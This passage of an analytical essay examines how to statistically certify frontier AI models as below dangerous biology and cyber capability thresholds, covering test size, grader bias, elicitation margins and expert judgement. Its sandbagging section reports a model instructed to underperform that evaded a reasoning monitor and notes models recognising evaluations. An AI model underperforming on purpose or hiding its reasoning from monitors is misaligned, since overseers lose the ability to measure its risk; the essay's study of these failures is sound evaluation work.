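- the result for each item on each run, and a list of items that share a procedure, program or author
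- the number of versions of the model that it tested, since every extra attempt is another chance to pass.

The High-level biology evaluations have thresholds between 31% and 80% and test sets of 60 to 322 items. These sets are large enough to separate a clearly weaker model from one at the threshold, so their size is not the main obstacle. Small test sets are a bigger problem in newer and more specialised tests. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, an exploratory test built from 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. Even a score of zero on 21 yes-or-no items would not be enough to certify a model below a 13% threshold.

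OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) fixes one smaller problem by separating the evaluations used to assess each level from "additional informational assessments". A joint test needs this distinction because a developer could otherwise decide afterwards which failures count. Removing a test can only make a pass more likely. OpenAI is considering retiring both the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench because models may have saturated them. Saturation is a good reason to introduce harder tests, but retiring these two without replacing them would make the joint test easier to pass.

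### When the items do not represent the threat

Even if a developer filled all these gaps, the 5% level would cover only errors from the random choice of items. A certificate would support the claim that the model rarely solves tasks like those in the test, but someone would still have to argue that these tasks are a good proxy for the danger.

OpenAI's four tests of High biology capability rest on its hypothesis that practical laboratory knowledge is one of the main bottlenecks for a novice. Two of them, ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, contain similar questions about faulty procedures, but only ProtocolQA's questions are published. Astra scores below the expert threshold on ProtocolQA and far above it on TroubleshootingBench. A developer who had used only ProtocolQA could have reported a valid pass at the 5% level for Astra, which OpenAI treats as High.

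OpenAI avoids creating hazards in its Critical-level tests by using a well-studied human protein, viruses that infect bacteria, and laboratory viruses that cannot reproduce. It acknowledges that these tasks are less relevant to the threat than the real design problem. A low score may still be informative, since OpenAI expects a model that can solve the real problem to do well on easier prediction tasks. This inference rests on a biological argument, which adding test items would not strengthen.

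Automated graders add another source of error. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological misuse and compared its AI judge with three human experts. On a 100-point scale, the judge rated the models' resistance to manipulation 23.8 points higher than the experts did, which makes the models look safer, and the harmfulness of their answers 18.4 points higher, which makes them look more dangerous. *FUSE* therefore uses the judge to rank models, not to measure absolute risk. A certificate needs an absolute measurement, so its evaluator would first have to correct such a judge against human grades.

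Uplift studies assess the threat more directly by measuring what people achieve with a model's help. In 2026, researchers ran a large uplift study on a model before its release. They set criteria for who counted as a non-expert, which threats were in scope, and how to estimate a material increase over public tools alone. The study covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack plans, and it treated help with writing new plans separately from help with improving existing ones. Specialists who graded the plans sometimes rated the instructions in model-assisted plans as equivalent to an expert's, but the study confirmed material uplift only in the radiological domain.

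That result does not certify the model in the other three domains. A test designed to detect uplift may miss it because there are too few participants or the grades are noisy. A certificate would require an upper confidence bound on the uplift in each domain, with every bound below the level that counts as material. Unlike the certificate, a set of tests to detect two kinds of uplift in four domains would need a correction for eight comparisons.

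### Weak elicitation and a safety margin

An evaluation measures what a model does with particular prompts, tools and time limits. Elicitation means getting the model to perform as well as it can. If elicitation is poor, the measured rate is too low, and adding test items only makes the evaluator more confident in the wrong number. OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound, because more prompting, further training or longer runs could bring out more capability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists seven of the 12 companies with such policies as addressing elicitation.

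The cyber results for GPT-6 Astra show how much this can matter. Irregular, a security company, tested the model in isolated environments without public internet access. It saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and the model solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's experts gave the same model web access and up to 64 helper agents, and it broke into a hardened browser and a hardened operating-system kernel. The targets differed, so nobody can say how much of the contrast comes from elicitation. But an inability argument based on Irregular's hardest challenges alone would have been wrong. (Zero successes in seven also leaves an upper bound of 35%, so it would have been weak even on its own terms.)

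A safety margin can allow for imperfect elicitation. Let $q$ be the success rate under the conditions of the evaluation and $p$ the rate that a determined attacker could reach with the same model. Suppose the evaluator is confident that the evaluation understates the attacker's rate by at most 5 percentage points, so that

$$q \ge p-0.05.$$

If the model is at or above the 20% threshold when an attacker uses it, its rate in the evaluation is at least 15%. The evaluator can therefore test the null hypothesis $q \ge 0.15$ instead of $q \ge 0.20$. With 40 items, a model at 15% has a 4.9% chance of solving 2 or fewer and a 13% chance of solving 3 or fewer, so the cut-off falls from 3 to 2.

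A specialist that could reach 20% in cyber but showed only 15% in the evaluation would pass 13% of the time without the margin and 4.9% of the time with it. The joint test works as before, and each capability can have its own margin.

The margin reduces the joint test's power. If the results are independent, a model with a measured rate of 5% on each capability passes 31% of the time with the margin, compared with 64% without it. To raise the chance of passing to about 80%, the developer would need 85 items per capability instead of 44.

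A larger shortfall soon makes a 40-item test useless. If the evaluation brings out only half of what an attacker could achieve, the test has to use a rate of 10%, and only a model that solves none of the items can pass. A model with a measured rate of 5% would pass 13% of the time. If the threshold is 5%, subtracting a 5-point margin leaves a rate of zero, and no model's rate can be below that.

A developer also needs a basis for choosing the margin. It could give the same items to a weak and a strong evaluation team and compare their scores, but this measures only the gap between those two teams. A margin of five points may be too small, since the treatment of refusals alone moved Astra's score on the tacit-knowledge test by 27 points.

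Evaluators also often have little time. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, got updated versions on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13. Early on, it found that a version without the external filters rarely refused one kind of dangerous request, and OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them. This was good for safety, but a certificate applies only to a fixed model under fixed conditions, so if the model changed partway through, someone would have to decide which results still count.

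### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, the model's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions the model had deliberately got wrong. For an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the monitor caught nearly all of them. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably detect covert sandbagging by GPT-6 Astra.

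The model was following instructions, so the experiment shows that it can hide its ability, not that it does so unprompted. The result still undermines any inability argument that relies on monitoring to rule out sandbagging. Mowshowitz also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did, and he worries about sandbagging in the biology results.

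A safety margin is a poor remedy here. Subtracting the 16-point drop in this experiment from a 20% threshold would leave 4%, and the model would then have to fail 74 items in a row to be certified. Even that may not be enough, because a model that recognises a test and deliberately underperforms can score zero on any number of items, and the exact test would then certify it with high confidence. The developer would need separate evidence that the model's scores reflect its full ability, such as results from training it to perform well on the same kind of task. This evidence would have its own error rate, which the 5% level does not include.

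### Expert judgement and a fixed rule

Critics argue that the frameworks and published results are too vague to support developers' conclusions. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, often because its thresholds used words like "severe" without measurable conditions. Phrases such as "as appropriate" left significant decisions open, and it was unclear who would make the final decision. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks may work better for managing risk inside a company than for holding the company accountable from outside.

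Their scores date from December 2025, before the current versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks, and cover written commitments, which may differ from what companies do. But the weakness the researchers describe is the one that stopped the audit of GPT-6 Astra. An outsider cannot check the claim that the model is below High in self-improvement without knowing the numerical threshold for High. This weakness also matters legally, because California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, and Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

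Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's complaint about statistical power applies fully to Irregular's seven hardest challenges, but much less to the 322 virology questions.

Developers can reasonably reply that a single statistical rule would miss things that experts notice. OpenAI's card has several examples. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into attacks, Astra scored 100%, but in one task it had used a different flaw that it remembered from training. On a protein-binding test with a threshold of 30%, Astra scored zero, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. Under the exact test, the zero would count as excellent evidence of inability. But OpenAI read the transcripts and found that some intermediate versions had learned from a variable's name how many correct answers there were. It has since retired the test.

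Judgement can also be more cautious than a rule. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology even though the model scored below one of the four indicative thresholds and two of the tests on which it scored above the threshold may no longer be informative. In August, OpenAI concluded from only a few days of results that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, and it announced this the next day. A company that waited for a full set of test items might have acted later.

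These examples are persuasive as arguments for having experts involved, but they don't show that experts should be able to overrule a failed test. The two directions have very different effects on the false-pass rate. If a model must pass the joint test and also satisfy the experts, their approval works like one more threshold, and the 5% limit holds however poor their judgement is. If experts may instead approve models that fail, the limit disappears. Suppose a dangerous model has a 5% chance of passing the test and the experts wrongly approve one in ten of those that fail. Its chance of release is then

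$$0.05+0.95\times 0.10=14.5\%.$$

A developer could therefore keep most of what it values in expert judgement. Experts could choose the tasks, set the safety margin and stop any release they distrust, as long as they decide on the tasks and margin before testing and cannot change a failure to a pass.
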